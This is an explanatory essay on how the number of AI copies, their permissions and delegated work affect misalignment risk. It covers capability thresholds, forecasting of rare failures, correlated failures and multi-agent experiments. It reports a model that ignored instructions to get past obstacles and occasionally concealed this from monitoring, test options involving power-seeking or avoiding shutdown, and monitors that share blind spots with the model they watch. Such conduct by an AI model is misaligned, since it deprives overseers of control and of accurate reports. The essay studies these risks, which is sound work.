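# How the number of AI copies, their access and the work delegated to them affect misalignment risk

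## What capability thresholds measure and what they leave out

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is misaligned if it pursues aims or acts in ways that its developer and users did not intend and would reject. How much harm a misaligned model could do depends partly on how capable it is, and AI companies have built their safety policies mostly around measuring capability. The harm also depends on how many copies of the model run, what those copies can access, and how much work people give them without checking it. A model that looks safe on capability tests might therefore be more dangerous in wide use than a more capable model that only a few people use.

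Company policies usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says a model calls for stronger safeguards. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the general form as an "if-then commitment". If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not ready. One of his examples is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that ordinary customers could not easily get that help from it.

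In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, compares the main measures that developers could use to set thresholds. Training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, is easy to count, but a small model can turn out to be dangerous and a large one harmless. A threshold based on the estimated probability and size of the harm would come closest to what people care about, but reliable estimates for AI are very hard to produce. Capability is a compromise between the two and has become the most common choice. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people use a system after its release.

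### The Critical cyber level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It has two levels, High and Critical. Both concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with tools attached, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

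OpenAI runs automated tests, with warning scores fixed beforehand, to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The testers try to draw out the most the model can do by using its strongest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and may ask for deeper study, for instance by human experts. If the results stay below the warning scores, the group can recommend taking no further action. If the group finds that a model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

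OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra met the Critical definition. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, extended its monitoring and paused internal work that fell short of the new controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that at this level Astra can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

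To meet the definition's condition about tools and access, a capability test supplies the access and measures what the model could then do. The definition does not specify how many copies will have such access once the model is in use, or who will watch them. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release of the same model, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The capability level a model reaches therefore does not determine how widely it is deployed, either.

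The framework does partly cover how a model is used. At the High cyber level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", and it lists restricted permissions among the ways to stop a misaligned model from doing harm. A significant change in how it deploys an existing model can also reopen the assessment, such as releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), letting customers fine-tune it, or adding significant new features. But the framework covers a changed deployment only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. On a plain reading, if a company ran a hundred times as many copies of a model well below High, the model would again be assessed on its ability, with the same result.

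OpenAI has since put more weight on access. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company wants to revise the framework and that one of its three safeguard principles is to limit what AI systems can access or affect. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. These measures address how to guard a model but leave open what should trigger the safeguards.

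### Some terms for use and access

If forty clerks at an accounting firm each open the same AI assistant, forty *instances* are running. An instance is a copy of the model with its own task and context. An *agent* is an instance that uses tools to take actions over many steps, instead of only answering questions.

The assistant's *affordances* are the tools, resources and connections through which it can affect the world, such as the firm's email, ledger and link to the bank. Its *permissions* determine which of these it may use, and for what. The firm might let it prepare payments but have a clerk send them. Another firm with the same software might let it send payments of any size, though the model's capabilities would be the same at both firms.

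*Delegation* means handing work to agents with little or no human review of each step. A partner who tells the assistant to close the month's accounts and reads only the final page has delegated the job, while one who checks every entry has mostly just saved typing time. *Deployment breadth* is the number of users, organisations and tasks that a model serves. The same assistant may also be booking appointments for a hospital and routing lorries for a supermarket.

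The last term, *propensity*, concerns the model's behaviour more than its surroundings. It is how often a model behaves in a given way, as distinct from whether it can. OpenAI does use the word when describing models that deliberately underperform in tests or undermine the safeguards around them. It treats both behaviours as areas for further research and sets no High or Critical levels for them.

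### The argument

With these terms the case against relying on capability thresholds alone goes roughly as follows.

1. A capability threshold triggers stronger safeguards when tests show that a model can do some named dangerous thing.
2. The tests measure what the model can do in a set-up that the testers choose. They do not measure how many instances will run, what permissions those will hold, or how much work people will delegate to them.
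3. The harm to expect from a misaligned model depends on these things as well as on its ability.
4. Use and access can grow while ability stays the same, and a weaker model can have more of both than a stronger one.
5. Therefore a model below a threshold, in wide use, can be more dangerous than a model above it in narrow use.

Someone who accepts this will also want a usage threshold, which depends on how much people rely on an AI system and what it can access, as well as what it can do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has adopted one.

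Saying that the tests examine "one copy" is slightly too strong, because a good scaffold can run several instances and divide a job among them, and OpenAI promises to test with the best scaffolds available. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. Even so, a test with a handful of instances is far smaller than a deployment with millions.

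Interest in the number of AI copies goes back at least to Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The essay asks what would follow if AI systems were only about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer, rather than vastly cleverer than any human, as the single system in the standard takeover story was. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the hardware that trained the first such system could afterwards run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumed 10^30 arithmetic operations for training and 10^14 per second for each running copy. On those figures, the training hardware could supply 10^16 seconds of work, which is about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies running for a year each. That is roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, not counting any copies run on machines rented with money the first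 ones earn.

In that essay, Karnofsky assumed rather than argued that AI systems would turn on people. He also assumed that the copies would coordinate and that each would have the skills of a well-paid professional. Anyone who applies the idea to a model below today's thresholds has to defend these assumptions or drop them, and the conclusion is weaker as a result.

Karnofsky's later work on tripwires (his word for capability thresholds) probably contains the best reply to the argument. To choose a tripwire, he imagines a model with the skills of some human expert, then asks what risks would arise if it "could be copied, run at scale, and deployed to many users". The threshold therefore already accounts for mass use. A model below it should be tolerable even if everybody has it, and counting the copies afterwards would add nothing.

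Capability thresholds are a reasonable response when the danger is a person who wants help with a weapon, because the harm then depends on a specific ability that the model either has or lacks. They are less useful for misalignment. A list of thresholds covers the abilities its author thought of and relies on assumptions about use made when it was written. An agent that already has a company's bank password, for example, could misuse the account without being good at hacking.

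Experts seem fairly open to thresholds based on things other than capability. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to respond to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. Participants generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold based on different metrics, including deployment context and a system's level of autonomy, and that not all thresholds need to be about the model. The researchers warn that their questions may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable in the first place. The survey also records only opinions, so it does not show whether wide use of a weaker model is dangerous.

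### Putting numbers on it

Schuett and colleagues define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For misalignment it helps to split the probability up further:

expected harm = consequential tasks × rate of harmful attempts × chance of success × damage

A consequential task is one where a bad action could do real damage. "Damage" is the average harm from a successful attempt. The table shows where each aspect of use enters the calculation, with invented figures for two models.

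| Factor | What can raise it | Model A, above the threshold | Model B, below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential tasks | More copies, broader deployment, wider permissions, more delegation | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Rate of harmful attempts | The model's propensity | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of success | Ability, wider permissions, less review | 50% | 5% |
| Damage per success | Ability, wider permissions, slower detection | 100 units | 1 unit |
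| Expected harm | | 5 units | 50 units |

Capability tests mainly help estimate how likely an AI's attempt to cause harm is to succeed and how much damage it would do. The clearest effect of running more copies is that AIs carry out more tasks. Broader permissions make harmless tasks consequential, as when an AI that could only draft payments can now send them. They also make a harmful attempt easier and a successful one more damaging. Delegating more work to AIs adds tasks and removes the person who might have caught the attempt.

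Model A is the more capable attacker. Its attempts succeed ten times as often as Model B's, and each success does a hundred times the damage. But A does so few tasks that its expected number of attempts is only 0.1, with 0.05 successes. B is expected to make about 1,000 attempts, of which 50 succeed. B's expected damage is therefore ten times A's, and the two would be equal if B did only one million tasks.

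The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. It requires the model's success rate on the attempts it actually makes, but testers usually know only the rate on tasks they chose themselves. A misaligned model that waited for a good moment would succeed more often than its test scores suggest. Nobody has a firm figure for how often a model will attempt something harmful across all the kinds of work people might give it. The example shows that the ordering of two models *can* flip, but not how often it does.

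### Small harms and catastrophes

The example has a more serious problem. A's worst single event does 100 units of damage and B's does 1. A has about a 5 per cent chance of causing a terrible accident and otherwise causes none, while B will cause about fifty minor ones.

Capability thresholds are meant for severe harms. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. He also explains that harms made up of many small incidents are different, because people can respond after the first few. If AI made fraud much easier, for example, the first incidents would lead banks to spend more on detecting it, which could reduce the danger before the losses grew too large.

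The invented figures support the argument's conclusion if "more dangerous" means a higher expected harm. But the thresholds are concerned with whether a catastrophe is more likely, and a large total is not enough to establish that. Someone has to show that scale or access changes the worst outcome.

It could do so if the failures happen together. If B's fifty expected accidents are independent, the chance of a hundred or more, enough to match one of A's, is less than one in a billion. But suppose every copy of B has the same hidden flaw, and a shared trigger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting it off in all ten million tasks and otherwise sets it off in none. The expected harm is still 50 units, but if the trigger occurs, there are ten million attempts at once, 500,000 succeed, and the damage is 5,000 times that of A's worst single event. This is an extreme case of correlated failure, in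 which many instances fail in the same way at the same time because they share weights, inputs or infrastructure. Real deployments presumably fall somewhere between independent failures and this extreme. The type of harm also matters, since half a million wrong bank transfers in one morning could start a panic, while the same number of wrong invoices would be a nuisance.

Access can make the worst outcome more severe even when there are few copies. If one instance of B controlled payments for a whole country instead of one firm, the damage from a single success might rise from 1 unit to 1,000, but its score on every test of hacking skill would stay the same. Delegation can also make the worst outcome more severe, though more slowly, if nobody checks the work until the damage has accumulated.

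It is harder to say in general whether copies can also do together what none of them could do alone. A thousand people can eventually dig a canal that none of them could dig alone, but they can't translate Pushkin if none of them knows Russian. It is not obvious which of these tasks a serious cyberattack resembles more.

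## An experiment in forecasting failures that appear only at deployment volume

The number of copies of a model matters even if the copies do not work together. Suppose a model misbehaves in one response per million. A developer who tests it on 3,000 queries has about a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour. If customers then send the model a billion queries a day, it will misbehave about a thousand times a day, even though the model has not changed since the test.

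In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to use small tests to predict failures that appear only at deployment volume. They point out that a test can miss a failure because people later send the model different kinds of queries, or because they send far more of them. To isolate the effect of volume, they drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same source.

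The risk here depends on the number of responses. As long as failures are independent, one copy that answers a million queries poses the same risk as a million copies that answer one each.

### How the forecast works

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal ninety-nine times and a harmful answer the hundredth time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. An ordinary test takes one answer per query, so a query that would go wrong once in a thousand tries usually looks as safe as one that never would. To tell them apart, the researchers either put the same query to the model many times and count the bad answers, or calculate the probability of one exact answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

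Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the next step is to see how those top values grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, which is roughly the highest value a developer should expect in a batch of n queries. A test of 1,000 queries gives a direct estimate of Q(100) and a less reliable one of Q(1,000), but the developer wants to know Q(n) when n is 100,000 or more.

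To get there, the researchers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the extremes of random quantities tend towards under fairly general conditions. If so, the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line once it is on a logarithmic scale:

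log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds, and a and b are constants. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-8 and the top query in 1,000 has one of 10^-4. The exponent has halved while the number of queries has grown tenfold, and the straight line means that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. The top query in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10^-2, or 1 per cent, and the top query in 100,000 one of 10 per cent. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures, because even the worst query would have gone wrong only once in 10,000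 tries.

### Behaviours tested and accuracy

The larger experiment concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about how to make each one. They measured how likely four models were to give harmful instructions in reply: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast those for 10,000 to 90,000.

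The other experiment is closer to misalignment. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model to set it up for a purpose such as sales or medical advice. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions with one acceptable option and one misaligned option. The misaligned options involved seeking power, avoiding being switched off, or copying the model's own weights or other important information to an outside location. The researchers wanted to find out whether any of these prompts would lead the model to choose the misaligned option, even though none was meant to trick it.

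The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

| Forecast | Error of the Gumbel method | Error of the bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful instructions: share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
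| Harmful instructions: chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choice: probability for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choice: share of system prompts that cause one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel method was clearly better than the alternative, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of their worst-query forecasts for harmful instructions came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In most of these misses, the forecast and actual probabilities were probably both tiny, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Accuracy improved with larger tests, and 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten when the researchers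 used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes deployment look safer than it is. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst-query risk 34 per cent of the time, and the bell curve did so 72 per cent of the time.

To estimate the chance of at least one bad answer, the researchers simulated up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the 100,000 they had. If query i has elicitation probability p_i, that chance is one minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). They found that the chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a bad answer. A developer could check every known attack, find that each nearly always fails, and still expect one to succeed if people make enough attempts.

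Most of the misuse results rest on the probability that the model produces one exact harmful sentence, or a key word within it. This is easy to calculate but is not quite what a developer fears, so the researchers ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 complete answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for the key word anywhere in the text. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the key word more than half the time. The researchers ran no such check for the misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations, which is a serious gap if the concern is agents with real permissions.

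### How far the line can go

The simulated deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean generating a billion queries. Jones and colleagues think their line would extend to such volumes with only slightly more extrapolation. This is optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and in a side experiment their forecasts tended to be too high, increasingly so the further they extrapolated. The result also depends on ten data points, which can vary a good deal between test sets.

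The method also does not cover changes in what people ask. Attackers adjust their queries when the first ones fail, and businesses find new uses for a model as it improves. A sample of last month's traffic does not include these new queries. The researchers suggest running the forecast continuously on live traffic, which would at least detect such changes as they happen.

Even so, the method partly addresses the complaint that tests ignore scale, because a developer can use it to account for volume before release. The result depends on n, the number of queries expected in use, so the same model can pass at n = 10,000 and fail at n = 10 million. A company that used such a forecast to decide on safeguards would have to state how much use it was planning for and repeat the calculation if demand exceeded that amount, which is partway to setting a usage threshold.

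A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), describes a way to measure the chance of a harmful answer to one query with far fewer samples. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, sample from that version, and reweight the results to estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas the same number of ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers about 95 per cent of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* had proposed this kind of shortcut because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute.

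*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning the model itself so that forecasts of its worst behaviour are accurate. The method uses a small set of tasks to make the forecast and a large set to represent deployment. Such a model would not necessarily fail less often, but its developer would have a better idea of what it was releasing.

Very rare events remain hard to measure. OpenAI has a method that simulates deployment to estimate how common a behaviour will be, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that it loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough. The paper's technique, RARETRAP, estimates the probability of extreme behaviour without access to a model's internals. The paper tests it on ten open-weight models and two frontier ones, with severe overuse of computing resources as the extreme behaviour.

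### Two in a million

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports a rate of misbehaviour in real use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily itself and released to a small number of customers. The model occasionally ignored instructions to get round technical obstacles. In less than 0.0002 per cent of completions (individual responses), Anthropic's monitoring also caught it being dishonest about these actions or trying to make them harder to notice.

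If the rate p equals the ceiling, it is 2 in a million. If each completion is an independent draw, the chance of at least one case in N completions is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Completions | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 500,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 10,000,000 | 20 | almost certain |

An agent that works for hours on one job produces many completions. If a typical job took 200 completions, a million would cover only 5,000 jobs, which a large company might hand out in a week.

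The true rate could be lower than the ceiling, and all the severe rule-breaking incidents that Anthropic saw came from earlier versions of the model. The true rate could also be higher, because the figure counts only what the monitoring caught. Monitoring covers most of the agents' work inside the company but only a sample of the rest. Automatic filters then discard most of the alarms, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. Monitoring would also miss concealment that was good enough, so concealment is harder to count than most kinds of misbehaviour.

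One case of concealment is also far from a catastrophe, and Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal behind any of the cases. The table is alarming only if a single failure could do great harm or many could happen at once.

### When copies fail together

The formula's weakest assumption is that copies fail independently. As the invented figures for Model B showed, a shared trigger can leave the expected harm unchanged but concentrate it in one disaster. If 10,000 copies of a model each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, the chance of ten or more failures that day is about one in nine million. If their failures are fully correlated, all 10,000 copies fail together on an average of one day in 10,000, and none fail on the other days.

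The table adds a case between the two, in which each copy has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing by itself and there is a 1 in 20,000 chance of a shared trigger that makes them all fail.

| | Independent | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 39% | 0.01% |
| Chance that all 10,000 fail | practically zero | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

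Making half the risk independent only halves the chance of the disaster. It also makes small failures much more common, which may be useful because people get a warning and can look for the cause.

Correlation between copies also makes testing less informative. A developer who runs 10,000 fully correlated copies for a day in the same conditions has in effect run one trial. To learn more, the developer would have to vary the conditions rather than add copies, without knowing which conditions matter.

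In its own assessment, Anthropic argues that if Mythos Preview ever attacked the company's systems, it would probably do so several times and the monitors would catch it. This argument assumes that attacks are roughly independent. When there are many opportunities, even the attack rate most likely to produce exactly one attack gives about a 63 per cent chance of either none or at least two. That figure is correct, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because 37 of the 63 points are the chance of no attack. If there is an attack, the chance that it is the only one is still 58 per cent at that rate. Repeated attacks become more likely than a single one only if the expected number is above about 1.3. If attacks came in clusters, single attacks would be rarer and the monitors would have more to find. But these monitors review work after it is done, so much of the damage could already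 have happened.

### The common-shock result

Insurers and banks have long dealt with this problem. A bank with many small loans can ignore any one borrower's bad luck, but it cannot ignore a recession, which hits all its borrowers at once. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

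Nagaraj and Lee model the harm done by agent k as a_k J + ξ_k. J is a shock common to all the agents, such as a faulty update to a model they all run on. It equals M with probability p and zero otherwise, and a_k is agent k's exposure to it. The term ξ_k is random harm specific to agent k, which is independent across agents and averages μ. Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, which at the 95 per cent level is the average harm in the worst 5 per cent of cases.

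As the number of agents grows, their individual bad luck averages out to μ, but the shock does not average out at all. If the average exposure is 1 and p is no more than 5 per cent, the expected shortfall per agent settles at

Mp/0.05 + μ

With M = 1, p = 0.03 and μ = 0.15, the average harm per agent in the worst 5 per cent of cases is 0.75, compared with an expected harm of 0.18 across all cases. The gap arises because the worst 5 per cent includes every case in which the shock strikes. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the figure would have fallen towards 0.15 as the fleet grew. These are averages per agent, so the total damage in a bad case still rises in proportion to the number of agents.

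In a separate simulation, a single customer-service agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses at the 99 per cent level. The reserve per agent falls to $153 with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 when all 256 run on the same underlying model.

Nagaraj and Lee stress that all these inputs are invented. The theorem also assumes the disputed point, that a shared model exposes agents to a common shock. If it does, running more agents does not reduce the danger. The theorem gives no reason to think that p is 3 per cent rather than one in a billion. But it does give people setting thresholds a reason not to assume that a large number of small deployments is safe because the failures will even out.

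Using different models helps only up to a point, the paper finds, because agents that share no model may still partly follow what the others do, and follow them more closely under stress. Their average harm is then μ/(1 − λ), where μ is the average harm if they ignored one another and λ is how strongly they follow one another. If λ jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 in bad times, average harm more than doubles for the whole group at once. It is not known whether real agents behave this way. In an experiment that Nagaraj and Lee cite, language models followed their own information rather than the crowd 61 to 97 per cent of the time, against 46 to 51 per cent for human professionals, but the experiment did not test the models under stress.

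### Evidence that models share errors

Some evidence suggests that language models tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the mistakes of 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 71 on another, and also looks at 20 models that rated résumés. When two models were both wrong on a benchmark question, they often gave the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, of similar size, or with the same base architecture. For two closely related Llama models from Meta, it was 97 per cent. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so making models more capable may not solve the problem.

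*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a more striking number, but it deserves less weight. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82. The paper warns that some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. The measure is also a problem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two people who independently answered "about 50 per cent" to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors. Part of the correlation therefore arises because some events surprise everyone.

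Both studies measure mistakes of knowledge or judgement, and neither shows models choosing to deceive at the same time. They also compare different models, whereas copies of a single model share all their weights and so should agree even more closely when given the same input. In practice their inputs differ, and a flaw triggered only by an unusual prompt will appear only in copies that receive that prompt. Anthropic thinks such a prompt would be unlikely to reach hundreds of copies over several days before someone noticed. This is plausible inside one closely watched company, but less reassuring for a popular product whose copies all load the same web page or software package within an hour.

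Shared errors also matter for supervision. Anthropic notes that agents which rarely misbehave can help check one another, provided that their failures are independent. It monitored Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, one of its own earlier models. Anthropic found no signs that its models would cover for each other, though it acknowledges that its tests were small and probably not very realistic. Even without colluding, a monitor can miss misbehavior if it has the same blind spot as the model it is monitoring, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that shared blind spots are more likely between models from the same developer.

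## Experiments on whether many copies can do what one cannot

Copies that share blind spots are bad at checking one another's work, and they might be bad at working together for the same reason. One could argue that if one copy of a model cannot find a flaw in a piece of software, a thousand copies cannot find it either, because they all have the same knowledge and blind spots. On this view, a test of one copy measures everything that many copies can do, and extra copies only give the model more chances to misuse its abilities.

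Copies could still help by making many separate attempts at a task, dividing the work, or sharing discoveries that others can build on. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on programming, mathematics and puzzles.

### Repeated attempts

The formula for rare failures, 1 − (1 − p)^N, also gives the chance of at least one success in N attempts when p is the chance that a single attempt solves the task. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries will nearly always fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 300. More attempts don't help if p is zero.

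In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts, using models that are now old. One test was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems for a model to fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each, and 56 per cent at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with a single attempt. If DeepSeek's model had had a 15.9 per cent chance on every problem, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so the 44 per cent it never fixed must be problems on which it had very little or no chance.

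The objection holds for some models. No model in the Pythia family solved any of a set of programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each, while the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent of them with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

Newer models also show diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 29 per cent of them in one run and 46 per cent at least once in 32. A second run added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Extra runs do occasionally solve a new problem, though. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new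 record on FrontierMath*, one of ten additional runs of GPT-5.4 solved a problem in the hardest tier that no model had solved before.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents performed much better when they could use more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) on each task. Agents solved about 8 per cent of its cybersecurity tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time went from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14 hours. An agent can use extra tokens for one longer attempt or for more attempts, so these figures do not isolate the effect of copies.

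Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Brown and colleagues took 10,000 answers from a small Llama model to each of a set of mathematics problems, and for 98 per cent of the problems at least one answer was right. But when they used a majority vote or a second model to pick the answer, they got only about 41 per cent right, hardly more than with 100 answers. AISI likewise found that extra compute helped most where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

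A threshold test scored on one attempt can therefore badly understate what a deployment could do. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each task in a hacking test, it will score about 1 per cent, far below any plausible warning level. But someone who can run it 300 times on each task and check the results will solve about 95 per cent of them.

This assumes that failed attempts do the attacker little harm. An attacker who can download the target software can try exploits repeatedly on a private copy without anyone noticing, but a bank may lock an account after three wrong passwords.

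### Dividing the work

A team can also split a job into parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations, using nine models and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Teams and single agents were allowed the same total amount of computation, so each team member could use less than a single agent.

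The table gives the changes relative to a single agent on the finance and Minecraft tasks, and the average success rate over all six sets.

| Design | How it works | Finance | Minecraft planning | Average success | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | – | – | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone and their outputs are joined unchecked | +57% | −70% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
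| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | +75% | −42% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A managing agent assigns and checks the work | +81% | −50% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A managing agent, plus some talk between workers | +73% | −39% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The finance tasks were easy to divide among agents. One could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third studied the company's operations, and the centralised design raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. The Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

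The error factor is an estimate, from the record of each run, of how far mistakes spread and create extra work, so a factor of 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many failed tasks. The independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 53 per cent for single agents. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the error factor did not significantly predict performance by itself. The independent teams did badly partly because nothing in their design picked out the best answer, the step that made repeated attempts work on software problems.

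Teams of agents tended to do better than a single agent when the single agent succeeded less than about 45 per cent of the time, and worse when it succeeded more often. A model below a capability threshold usually fails most of the dangerous tasks when it works alone. If the pattern holds for those tasks, working in teams would most improve the results of models that pass the safety tests.

Kim and colleagues tried at most nine agents. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran up to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6-sol. The agents had six hours to rebuild well-known programs from scratch without internet access. They had no manager, so each agent claimed a piece of the job, announced what it was doing, tested its work and merged it into a shared version. On the five hardest programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19 per cent with one agent to 29 per cent with 128.

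The researchers ran the largest team, of 1,024 agents, on one program, the document converter pandoc. The pass rate rose from 34 per cent with one agent to 51 per cent with 128, but only to 55 per cent with 1,024. The comparison is with one agent working for six hours, and some of the gain may come from the extra compute. But larger teams were also faster. A team of 128 passed 30 per cent of the tests within half an hour, while a team of eight needed an hour and a half.

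### Sharing discoveries

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the objection. The researchers used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. These games are now easy for the newest models. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it still failed most of them, which left room for teamwork to improve the results.

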